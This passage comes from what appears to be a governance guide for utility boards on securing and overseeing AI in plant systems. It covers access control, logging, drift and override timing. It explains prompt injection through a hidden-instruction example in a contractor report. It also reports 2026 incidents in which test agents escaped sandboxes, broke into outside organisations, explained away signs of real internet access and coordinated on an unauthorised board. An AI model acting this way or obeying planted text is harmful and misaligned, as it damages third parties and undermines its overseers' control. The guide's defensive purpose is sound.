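The term "outbound only" can be misleading because an ordinary network connection also carries replies. If a pump controller contacts its vendor's cloud, the cloud may be able to send new settings back over the same connection. The engineers should be able to explain what stops this.

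**One-way transfer** gives the clearest answer because the device, a data diode, physically can't carry traffic backwards. During an attack, the firm can cut every other link and still see what the plant is doing. But a diode doesn't check whether the data is safe or true. Some designs use two diodes, one each way, and rely on software on the plant's side to deal with whatever comes in. The NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", meaning a known bad design. If a manager says the plant has diodes, it is worth asking how many and which way they point.

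**A brokered connection** suits people and systems that need occasional access. The firm can open it for one job and close it afterwards. One gateway for all vendors is easier to secure than a separate entrance for each, and if one vendor is breached, the firm can cut it off without disconnecting the others. Without a gateway or internal divisions in the network, a contractor who connects to service one machine may be able to reach all of them.

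Suppliers have a reasonable argument for standing access, because an AI in the cloud that adjusts equipment every five minutes can't wait for someone to approve each session. It is usually better to move the model into the plant. At Hill Road the model runs on the controller, so its constant traffic stays inside the station, and the vendor should need a brokered session only for updates. The company then needs local computing and has to accept slower updates. If a supplier says its product can't work this way, management should treat the connection as an exception and document the case for it. According to the NCSC, that document should cover why the firm needs the connection, the benefit, the risk it will accept, what a breach could do, what the plant would come to depend on, and which senior person owns the risk.

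### What makes it read-only?

The NCSC advises that monitoring, analysis and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment. The protections behind a promise that an AI can only read data vary widely in strength. The weakest is a setting in the vendor's software, which an update could change. Many older industrial protocols don't check who sent a command, so any software that can reach a controller may be able to operate it, even if the vendor intended the software only to read data.

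A firewall that can interpret industrial commands is stronger than an ordinary one, because it can allow requests for readings and block changes to settings. A one-way data diode is stronger still. A firewall may be enough for a forecast of tomorrow's demand, but a board could reasonably insist on a diode between a cloud-based AI and a chlorine dosing system.

### A separate identity for every agent

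An agent's privileges are what its login allows it to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the harm excessive privileges can cause with an imaginary company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, which appear in the records as the trusted agent's normal work.

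The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its approved task requires, for only as long as the task takes. An agent that drafts repair orders should be able to create a draft but not issue or cancel an order. The firm should check the agent's permission at each request, because someone may have withdrawn it since the agent started. The agent must also be unable to widen its own access.

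An agent with more access than the person instructing it can do damage without any break-in. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to almost any file. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The system has to check the person's permissions as well as the agent's.

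Each agent also needs its own identity and digital keys. If four agents share a password, nobody can tell which one changed a setting, and the firm can't shut out one without shutting out all four. The agencies want firms to keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to any agent that isn't on it, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running.

An AI agent's credentials should expire quickly, ideally when its task ends, so that a stolen one is soon useless. The drawback for an essential service is that the agent will stop if the system that issues the credentials fails. This is acceptable if staff can carry on without the agent, but if they can't, the firm has given it too important a role.

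### Instructions hidden in data

An agent built on a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require a login, so passwords can't prevent it.

At a water company, an AI maintenance agent might read reports from contractors. One report could contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to mark every overdue inspection as complete. A person reading the report wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent might follow it, using access that the company legitimately gave it.

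Suppliers may say their product filters out such instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends filters, but says controls on inputs only "partially mitigate" many common risks. It is safer to assume that some instructions will get through and to limit what they could achieve. An agent that reads material from outside the firm shouldn't be able to command equipment. The agencies suggest dividing the work between agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and another that acts. This helps only if something checks what passes between them, since it could include the attacker's instructions.

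False vibration readings can mislead a model that uses them to predict bearing failures, even though the model can't follow instructions hidden in text. The firm therefore needs to know who can alter the model's data.

### Vendors, hosting abroad and foreign orders

A vendor may want to train its models on a utility's data along with data from other customers. The utility benefits too, because a model trained on 50 pumping stations will probably recognise a failing pump sooner than one trained on four. But the vendor, and perhaps anyone who uses the shared model, could learn how the utility runs. That risk may be worth taking for vibration readings from a standard pump, but it is not worth taking for control logic or anything that describes the safety systems.

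CISA recommends a data usage policy that states where the data is kept, how it is transmitted, and how it is encrypted and stored. The policy should also have separate terms for storing data, using it to provide the service, and using it for training, because a vendor can truthfully say "we don't sell your data" while doing all three. The accountable owner also needs to know whether the vendor passes data to another company, such as the developer of the language model its product uses.

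CISA warns that foreign companies are subject to their own countries' laws and may have to follow government directions that are against the customer's interests. Storing the data locally doesn't necessarily solve this, because a foreign company that runs the data centre may still have to obey its own government. So a board should ask where the data is and who controls the company that holds it. Foreign governments' powers vary, so the board will need a lawyer to assess the risk for a particular vendor.

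If the utility keeps the keys, encryption helps protect mainly stored data. A cloud AI usually has to process data in readable form, so its host could see the data then. Encryption also doesn't help if an order requires the vendor to stop serving the utility. The strongest protection for data whose disclosure could endanger the public is not to send it.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, believed it was testing several models in sealed environments. In July 2026 it discovered that the models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The company gives its own account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

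An outside partner had built the environments used to test the models' hacking skills. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either of them knowing. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape from one of its own test environments, and found the three incidents the next day. By 30 July it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

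Anthropic's first review missed a set of records in which the company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. That incident, the earliest known, happened about six months before the review began.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to risk harm to complete their task. Telling an AI that it has no internet connection is therefore no substitute for removing the connection, and a firm can't count on the AI to report a connection it finds.

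These models were instructed to hack and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a maintenance agent at a utility would exceed its limits. They show more clearly that competent people can be wrong about a network connection for months. A utility with decades of undocumented changes to its network has less reason to be confident about its connections than Anthropic had.

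In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants that configuration verified before every test and internet access blocked by default. It has also added monitoring that can stop a run in progress and asked outside testers to follow similar rules.

A utility can check its own AI in much the same way. Someone independent of the vendor uses the AI's machine and login to try things that should fail, such as opening an outside website, reading another station's data and changing a setting on a spare controller. Plant engineers should agree on the method first, because some old equipment stops working when a security tool probes it. The utility should repeat the test after each update or network change.

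The NCSC also recommends scanning, from outside, every internet address the firm owns, including those it thinks are unused. Criminals use similar tools, so any plant equipment that shows up needs immediate attention. Scanning won't find every way in, and may miss a radio link that somebody installed years ago and that appears on no diagram.

### An access map

A board can ask for all of this on one page. The map below covers an agent that the fictional water company wants to buy. The agent would run in the vendor's cloud, read about pump condition and draft repair orders for a supervisor to issue. The company has set up a trial version.

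| What the agent can reach | Read or command | Route | Login | Who else sees the data | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump readings | Read | Copy in the buffer network | Agent's own; expires daily | Vendor; no training allowed | 2 September 2026: agent couldn't reach the original |
| Repair records | Read; create drafts | Maintenance database | Agent's own; expires after each job | Vendor; no training allowed | 2 September 2026: agent couldn't issue an order |
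| Contractors' reports | Read | One shared mailbox | Agent's own; read-only | Vendor; no training allowed | 3 September 2026: agent couldn't open other mailboxes |
| **Control logic and network diagrams** | Read | Uploaded to the vendor's cloud | Vendor staff accounts | Vendor and a hosting company abroad; training allowed | None |
| **Pump controllers** | Read and command | Standing inbound access | Shared password; never expires | Vendor's support staff | None |
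| **Treatment works** | None | "No connection", according to the network diagram | None | Nobody | Never |

The first three entries are sound. Any one of the three in bold should stop the approval.

The company has uploaded its control logic and network diagrams to the vendor, though the agent needs neither of them to draft a repair order. It should stop the uploads, ask the vendor to delete the files and get a written answer on whether they have already been used to train any model. Someone may have kept a copy even if the vendor deletes the files, so the security team should plan as though an outsider may have the diagrams.

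The agent's access to the pump controllers goes far beyond its job. This access is more dangerous because the agent also reads contractors' reports, and an instruction hidden in a report could lead it to send a command to a pump. If the vendor says the agent would never use this connection, the vendor should have no objection to removing it. Vendor engineers who need to service the controllers can use a brokered session under their own names.

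Nobody has checked the diagram that the treatment works entry is based on, even though that entry looks the safest. Before approving the purchase, the company should test whether the agent's login can reach the works and record the date and result in the last column.

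## How the AI is watched, and what reaches the board

A test of what an AI can access goes out of date as the model, the plant and the network change, so somebody has to keep monitoring the AI. A manager who says "we monitor it around the clock" may only mean that a server checks whether the software is running. The software can run without interruption for months while its advice gets worse. To notice the decline, staff need a record of what the AI did and something independent to compare it with.

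### What to record

CISA and its partners tell firms to log and timestamp the inputs and outputs of every AI component in operational technology. Investigators usually need a little more. Here is one entry from the log at Hill Road.

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 October 2026, 02:14:05 | Which other events happened at the same moment |
| Inputs, as the AI received them | Pressure 3.4 bar; flow 41 litres a second; motor current 62 amps | Whether the fault lay in the model or in its data |
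| Output | Cut pump speed from 78% to 74% | What the AI tried to do |
| Action | Speed fell to 74% | Whether the equipment obeyed or an operating limit blocked the command |
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Identity | An account that only this AI uses | Whether the AI, an operator or the vendor sent the command |
| Operator's response | None | Whether anyone overruled it |

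The model version is easy to leave out of the log. If homes near Hill Road lose pressure in October, engineers with a log that includes version numbers may find within minutes that the pumps began to slow on the night of a vendor update. Without version numbers, they could spend days looking for a leak.

Logs matter even more for language models, because a model can answer the same input differently each time, so engineers can't recreate an event by running the model again. Some tools are designed to explain a model's decisions, but CISA calls it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology.

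The company should keep the log where neither the AI nor the vendor can change it. The EU's AI Act will set a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems, which is too short to compare one winter with the next. Two years would be a better minimum. A controller that acts every five minutes produces only about 105,000 log entries a year, which cost very little to store. Logs describe how the plant runs, so they need the same protection as its other data.

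### What to compare it with

A log shows what the AI did, but not whether it was right. Three comparisons help, and each has a blind spot.

| Compare the AI with | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier results on a fixed set of past cases | A new version that performs worse than the old one | Changes in the plant since those cases |
| A sensor that the AI doesn't use | Bad readings and wrong predictions | A fault that affects both sensors |
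| What the operators did | Advice that experienced staff reject | Mistakes that the operators also make |

For the fixed test, the company might keep 500 past cases whose outcomes it knows and run every new version on them before installing it. The vendor shouldn't have these cases, because if it trains the model on them, a high score won't show how well the model handles new ones.

The second sensor needs separate wiring and calibration. Two gauges calibrated with the same faulty instrument will show the same wrong reading. Staff can also provide a check, and CISA suggests training them to test the AI's output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against their own senses. An experienced operator may hear that a pump is failing while the screen shows it as healthy.

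When the AI and an operator disagree, the log should also record which of them turned out to be right. Otherwise the company will know how often they disagree but not which one to rely on.

### Drift after a sensor replacement

Suppose the pressure sensor at Hill Road has read 0.3 bar too low for years, and the AI learned to run the pumps from those readings. A technician then replaces it with an accurate sensor, and the reading jumps by 0.3 bar although the actual pressure has not changed. The AI treats the jump as excess pressure and slows the pumps until the reading returns to its old level. Real pressure is now 0.3 bar lower than before, and people at the top of the hill have weak showers, even though no equipment has failed.

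The evidence would probably appear in this order:

1. Within minutes, the new sensor's readings no longer have their usual relationship to those of a second gauge on the same pipe.
2. Within hours, the AI chooses lower speeds than it used to for the same flow.
3. Within days, operators start to overrule it.
4. Within weeks, customers complain and the monthly performance figures get worse.

The first sign is a change in the data going into the AI. Engineers can catch it with statistical process control, a method that CISA suggests for finding outliers in a maintenance model's predictions. They measure the average difference between the two gauges and how much it varies. If the old sensor read 0.30 bar below the second gauge on average, with a standard deviation (the usual scatter) of 0.05 bar, they might set the alert at three standard deviations, so that any difference outside 0.15 to 0.45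 bar triggers a check. After the replacement the difference is about zero, so the first reading triggers a check.

Accuracy figures reveal drift much later because the company has to wait for the outcome. If a model predicts failures 30 days ahead, the company can't fully judge a prediction until the 30 days have passed.

Checking the inputs isn't enough, though. A dry summer can change the flow while the model is still accurate, and an engineer then wastes time on a false alarm. Missing a real problem is worse. If a manufacturer switches to a bearing that vibrates less before it breaks, every reading will look normal, and the first sign of drift will be a breakdown that the model missed. Slow changes are also hard to see. A sensor that gathers dirt over a year never produces a sudden jump in its readings, and a model that retrains every night will learn the false readings as normal. Engineers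 should therefore compare today's data both with last week's and with data from a fixed period when they knew the plant was healthy.

The easiest protection is to require maintenance technicians who replace a sensor feeding an AI to record the old and new readings side by side, and to tell the AI's accountable owner before the new sensor goes live.

### Twelve alarms, two of them real

In CISA's generator example, the AI is meant to detect failures 30 days in advance. The example requires false alarms to be "rare" but gives no number. Elsewhere, the guidance tells firms to compare false alarms with how often real failures occur.

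A hypothetical company has 200 generators, 1% of which will fail in the coming month. Its model detects 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy generators.

| | Generators | Share that set off an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to fail | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Healthy | 198 | 5% | 9.9 |
| Total | 200 | | 11.8 |

The company gets about 12 alarms in the month, and about 2 are real. The vendor could still truthfully call the model 95% accurate, since it gives the right answer for 190 of the 200 machines. A model that never raised an alarm would be right about 198 of them, or 99%, but would miss every failure. Directors should therefore ask how many alarms were real and how many failures the model missed, and ignore the overall accuracy figure.

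Catching more failures would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Even if the model caught 99% of failures, only about one alarm in six would be real. Cutting false alarms from 5% of healthy machines to 1% would leave about four alarms a month, half of them real.

Ten false alarms a month may be worth accepting. If an inspection costs £1,000 and a breakdown costs £100,000, the company wastes £10,000 on inspections and avoids nearly £200,000 in breakdowns, less the cost of the repairs. The false alarms are no longer worthwhile if each one automatically shuts down a generator, because the company then has ten needless shutdowns a month, or if engineers stop inspecting after finding nothing wrong five times out of six.

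The fictional company in CISA's example would judge success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. None of these targets directly measures false alarms or missed failures. A missed failure would eventually show up as downtime, but a poor model that misses only one or two failures a year could, by chance, look fine for a while.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

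A director should also ask what the 5% is a percentage of. The example assumes one verdict per generator each month. If the model checked every generator once an hour and raised a false alarm on 5% of the healthy ones each time, it would produce about ten false alarms an hour. Many would be repeats for the same machine, and an operator would see them all unless the software grouped them.

According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the main alarm guides for the process industries (EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) say an operator can manage a long-term average of at most 12 new alarms an hour. ABB, which sells control systems, uses six an hour as a rule of thumb in *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing its job well*. The generator model alone could use up most or all of an operator's capacity, leaving little or none for alarms from the plant itself.

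Many control rooms had little spare capacity even before AI. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, the target in normal running, and about a quarter averaged one or two in that time. The remaining consoles, roughly four in ten, were above the level that EEMUA, the engineering users' association behind the first of the guides, called "manageable". The study is two decades old, so a board should ask for its own firm's figure.

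ABB calculates the alarm rate by dividing a month's alarms by the hours operators worked. A control room with one operator always on duty has 720 operator hours in a 30-day month, so 3,600 alarms would mean five an hour. That rate is acceptable, but a badly connected AI that added ten alarms an hour would raise it to 15.

An average alarm rate can hide the worst hours. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the chemical engineers' professional body IChemE, describes an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A burst main can easily cause a flood, which is a bad time for an AI to add a minor alert, such as a reminder about a bearing. As well as the number of alarms, the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness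 by rationalising control room alarms* covers whether the high-priority alarms help operators understand what is happening.

IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, which suggests sending other alerts to the people who handle them. A warning that a generator may fail in 30 days belongs on the maintenance planner's list, and a drift alert should go to the engineer who looks after the model. CISA would ideally put the AI's performance on the operators' existing screens, which is sensible as long as the display doesn't sound an alert every time a number changes.

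### Six measures for the board

CISA advises firms to set performance indicators for AI and review them regularly with vendors, operators and governance boards, but it doesn't say what a board should see. The table lists six measures for the water company. Only the alarm limits come from published guidance. The other thresholds are invented starting points, which the company should adjust once it has several months of its own data.

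| Measure | Threshold | What management does beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| AI warnings that proved real, and failures it missed | Fewer than one in ten real, or any missed failure that interrupts supply | Reviews the model within a week |
| Time the AI's data or predictions disagreed with an independent sensor | More than 1% of running hours at any site | Suspends AI control there until engineers find the cause |
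| AI decisions that operators overruled | Below 1% or above 10% | Examines a sample of decisions |
| Alarms per operator hour | Above 6; never above 12 as a monthly average | Above 6, adds no new AI alarms; above 12, removes some |
| Commands that operating limits blocked | More than five a month at any site | Finds out whether the model or the limit is wrong |
| Longest time between an AI fault starting and somebody noticing | More than one shift | Changes the monitoring |

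Management should act as soon as the AI crosses a threshold, and the board should see afterwards what management did. The owner needs to agree in advance on the thresholds for going back to a system without AI, because it is much harder to choose them fairly while the AI is failing and the savings are at stake.

The report should show the worst site as well as the average. If one of 40 pumping stations disagrees with its independent sensor 20% of the time and the others never do, the average is 0.5% and the company appears well within its limit. A period with no log should appear as "no data", because a zero would suggest there were no problems. Someone who doesn't report to the accountable owner should check the figures each year, so that managers can't leave out bad news as managers at Blue Bell did.

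### When operators almost never overrule the AI

An overrule rate near zero, like a perfect approval rate, may reflect excellent advice or automation bias. It may also mean that overruling takes too many steps, or that operators overrule the AI without recording it. Some may dislike having to explain themselves to a manager.

The board should see the override rate together with the number of AI decisions that later proved wrong, because the rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and later measurements show that 20 were wrong. If operators overruled only two, at least 18 wrong recommendations got through. If only one had been wrong, two overrules would be nothing to worry about.

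A high override rate needs an explanation as well. The AI may be poor, or operators may distrust it for reasons unrelated to its performance. A sudden rise at one site, like the one after the sensor replacement, can be an early sign of drift. Managers shouldn't set operators a target rate, since people who lose a bonus for overruling the AI will do it less often whether or not the AI is right.

### What late detection and late notice cost in 2026

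Quarterly measures are far too slow for some events. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into other organisations' systems, and both times the people who needed to know found out late.

One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May the models under test had reached the open internet and a team inside OpenAI had noticed. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than six weeks later. Hugging Face detected it without outside help and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source five days after the disclosure.

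The agents had obtained credentials and downloaded source code. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that a later independent review found that roughly 700 agents had attacked over six days. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A team had seen one of these signs at the time, though such signs are always clearer in hindsight.

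The other victim was an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
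| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
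| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |

Ninety-two days passed before the Prime Minister's office knew of the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of them to find it and about 29 more to tell the agency, and the other nine passed inside the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay in giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts". A company can reasonably take time to check facts and still send a first warning that says which ones it hasn't yet confirmed.

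The agency was slow too. Its cyber security centre operated around the clock, but nobody read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and validation began only after the weekend. The government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators were to examine why.

The direct harm was small, but the political consequences were much larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review and announced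 plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" report cyber security incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The law doesn't yet set a reporting deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the recommendations only ask officials to consider time limits.

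A utility could be in either organisation's position. Its own agent might get into a supplier's system, or someone else's agent might get into the utility's. A 92-day delay did little damage to a statistics portal, but an altered chlorine setting could make people ill on the first day.

### Events that go to the chair within hours

The board should agree a short list of events that management must report to its chair without waiting for a meeting. For the water company, the list could be:

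- The AI may have contributed to an injury, unsafe water or a loss of supply.
- The AI took an action that its list of permitted choices forbids, or reached a system that it shouldn't be able to reach.
- An operator tried to take the AI out of use and couldn't.
- Someone altered, deleted or switched off the log of an AI that controls equipment.
- The accountable owner suspended an AI for safety reasons, or somebody restarted one over the owner's objection.
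- An outsider reported that the company's AI had entered its systems, or that an AI had entered the company's.

A reasonable deadline for the call is four hours after a member of staff first suspects one of these events. If the deadline runs only from confirmation, the investigation can delay the call for weeks. The owner makes the call, or the duty manager does if the owner is unavailable. The caller says what has happened, what remains uncertain, who is in charge and when the next call will be.

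Early calls can produce false alarms and lead the chair to interfere, and some executives will object to them for those reasons. The list should be short enough to produce only a few calls a year, and the chair shouldn't direct the engineers. The chair should check whether the owner has the authority and staff to respond, whether someone is notifying regulators and anyone else at risk, and whether the full board needs to meet.

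The company can run a simple drill to test whether a warning from outside reaches the board. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, someone sends a message, marked as a drill, to the public address for security reports, saying that an AI has entered the company's network. If nobody has phoned the chair by ten, the directors can start fixing the way these reports are passed on when Monday comes.

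## Whether an operator can overrule the AI at once

The AI may be making things worse while the duty manager is still phoning the chair, so the operator on shift needs an override that works in time and without the AI's cooperation. Half an hour is quick enough for a reservoir but far too slow for a power line. Managers often tell boards that operators can override a system "at any time", which can be true even when the override takes too long to be much use.

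### How long "at once" is

An override works only if it finishes before the harm starts:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the plant to respond < time to harm

The clock starts when the AI makes its mistake, which may be well before any alarm sounds.

The fictional water company's AI only recommends a chlorine dose. Suppose management asks the board to let the AI set the dose itself. Badly dosed water would take 45 minutes to reach the first customers. People might not fall ill for hours after that, but the company can't take back water that has already reached them, so an operator would have 45 minutes to overrule the AI.

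On the day shift, a chlorine analyser separate from the AI alerts the operator after 10 minutes. The operator takes 5 minutes to decide that the reading is real, then 2 minutes to overrule the AI and order a diversion. The valves take another 15 minutes to send the bad water to waste and bring in supply from a reservoir. Correcting the dose alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't affect water that has already passed the dosing point.

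| Minutes | Day shift | Night shift | Hot evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decide | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plant responds | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **32** | **47** | **32** |
| Water reaches customers | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Result | 13 minutes to spare | 2 minutes late | 2 minutes late |

The night shift fails because a lone operator has to wake a supervisor before diverting a town's water. Letting the operator divert it without that call brings the total back to 32 minutes at no cost. Water usually moves more slowly at night, which would give the operator extra time, but the company shouldn't count on that time until it has measured it.

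The problem is harder to fix on a hot evening. People use 50% more water, so it travels faster and arrives in 30 minutes. Even if the operator decided in 2 minutes, the full response would take 29 minutes, which leaves too little margin. Valves that automatically divert the water when the analyser gives a bad reading would cut the response to 25 minutes, because the operator would not need to decide or act. Without these valves, the AI shouldn't set the dose in hot weather.

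The times should be measured, and the slow ones matter most. If operators usually notice in 10 minutes but one in ten takes 25, the day shift's total rises to 47 minutes in those slow cases, so about one override in ten comes too late. Optimistic guesses can be badly wrong, as Boeing found after assuming that pilots would react within four seconds.

### When seconds rule people out

On a power grid, the time to harm can be a few seconds. A grid's frequency is the rate at which its current alternates, 50 hertz in Europe, and it falls when demand exceeds generation. Suppose a large power station fails and the frequency starts to drop by 0.25 hertz a second. If protective equipment begins to disconnect customers at 48.8 hertz, it would do so after 4.8 seconds, while an operator was still reading the alarm.

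No training or authority can make an operator fast enough to overrule the AI during a frequency event, so the grid has to rely on conventional protection and on operating limits that the AI can't change. The operator can still take the AI out of frequency control before a storm or after a bad event, but that only protects against later events.

CISA notes that suppliers now make devices with built-in models that predict changes in grid frequency. Showing the prediction on a screen is fairly harmless, but if it triggers a battery, the AI is controlling the grid too fast for anyone to supervise. When an operator would not have time to intervene, a board should treat the decision as fully automatic and not count the operator's presence as a safeguard.

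### Four ways to stop an AI

"Stop" can mean several different acts, and staff who use the word loosely may reach for the wrong one.

| Act | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one action | Cancels a command, or replaces it with the operator's own | The AI sends the same command again five minutes later |
| Suspend the AI | Tells the software to stop issuing commands | The software may not obey, and work it has already passed on continues |
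| Cut its connection | Blocks its network link or login, so that commands can't arrive | The equipment may keep following the last command it received |
| Return to fallback | Hands the process to conventional automation or to staff | The fallback may be out of date, or too few people may know how to run it |

Rejecting a single action is enough for an isolated mistake. But if the operator has to do this three times in an hour, the AI should be taken out of use, because an operator who is busy correcting it isn't watching anything else.

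Operators can often suspend an AI with an on-screen button, but that may not be an override, because the button can depend on the AI's own software. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use those tools. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports similar guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026. Besides stopping the agents' own processes, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models.

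Disconnecting the AI does not always undo its last command. If a chlorine doser holds its last setting when it loses contact with the AI, any wrong dose will continue after the AI is disconnected. The safest arrangement is a single control that both disconnects the AI and returns the equipment to its fallback setting. At Hill Road, one switch on the local panel could block the AI's commands and set the pumps to a fixed speed.

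The override must also work when other systems fail. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns that the AI agent, the override and the backup application may all rely on the same login service. If that service fails, the operator loses all three at once. A physical switch or a local account that needs no outside connection avoids this.

The operator may not be the only person who can stop the AI. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer should make that decision when AI is part of a firm's software. It also describes a bill, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to halt them. This power may be a good idea, but a utility whose agent runs on one of those models could lose the agent at any moment because of someone else's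 decision. The fallback therefore has to start automatically when the AI becomes unavailable.

### A fallback that can carry the load

CISA wants every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation. Traditional automation is usually the better choice because it starts quickly and doesn't need extra staff. Either fallback deteriorates if nobody uses it.

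One cause is outdated settings. The conventional controller at Hill Road may still hold the pump speeds that suited the district in 2025, before 300 new homes were built at the top of the hill. Another is an abrupt handover. If the AI is running a pump at 80% of its maximum speed and the old controller starts from 60%, the sudden change in pressure could burst a weak main. To prevent this, engineers design a "bumpless transfer", in which the controller taking over starts from the current value and moves gradually to its own.

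A fallback that works at one site may also fail when every site needs it at once. Suppose a faulty vendor update reaches all 40 of the company's pumping stations overnight, and staff have to visit each one to set the pumps by hand. With six field staff and half an hour per station, including the drive, the job takes seven rounds, or three and a half hours. Storage tanks might supply some districts in the meantime, but not all. A board that hears "we can always run it manually" should ask how many sites the night staff could run that way at the same time.

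### Work that continues after the stop

An AI agent can start tasks that continue after the agent itself is stopped. The title of Gleb Tsipursky's Water Online column, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, summarizes well what a utility needs. Suppose a water company's maintenance agent has spent the evening planning repairs, exceeding the authority the company gave it, and the operator stops it at midnight. Repairs it has already scheduled could still go ahead unless the stop command also reaches them.

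| Where the work is waiting | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own task list | Three more repair orders to draft | Suspending the agent |
| A second agent that the first one started | Comparing prices for a new pump | Withdrawing the second agent's login too |
| The company's control system | A command to close a valve at 3 a.m. | An operator deletes it from the schedule |
| Another company | An order that a supplier has already accepted | A phone call to the supplier |

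The valve is the dangerous case because the command to close it sits in an ordinary schedule, so it will close at 3 a.m. even if the company has switched off and deleted the agent. The operator can't cancel a command without knowing it exists, so the agent's log has to record everything it has sent to other systems. Gulf News likewise notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent.

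To make an AI agent easier to overrule, a firm should run the tasks it delegates under the same limits as the agent and end their permission when the agent's permission ends. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill to test this. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued message to a vendor and a queued account update, and withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the logins no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

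Firms that use several agents need to be able to stop them together. In the attack on Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to an independent review cited by Homeland Security News Wire. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, but a utility that tests its agents one at a time could still miss what happens when one stops and another picks up its unfinished work.

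### Restarting is a separate decision

An operator may have to stop an AI on suspicion alone, but nobody should restart one without first finding out what happened, because there is usually time to do so. An outage at Microsoft in November 2026, which neither AI nor an attacker caused, shows that restoring a service does not by itself restore normal work.

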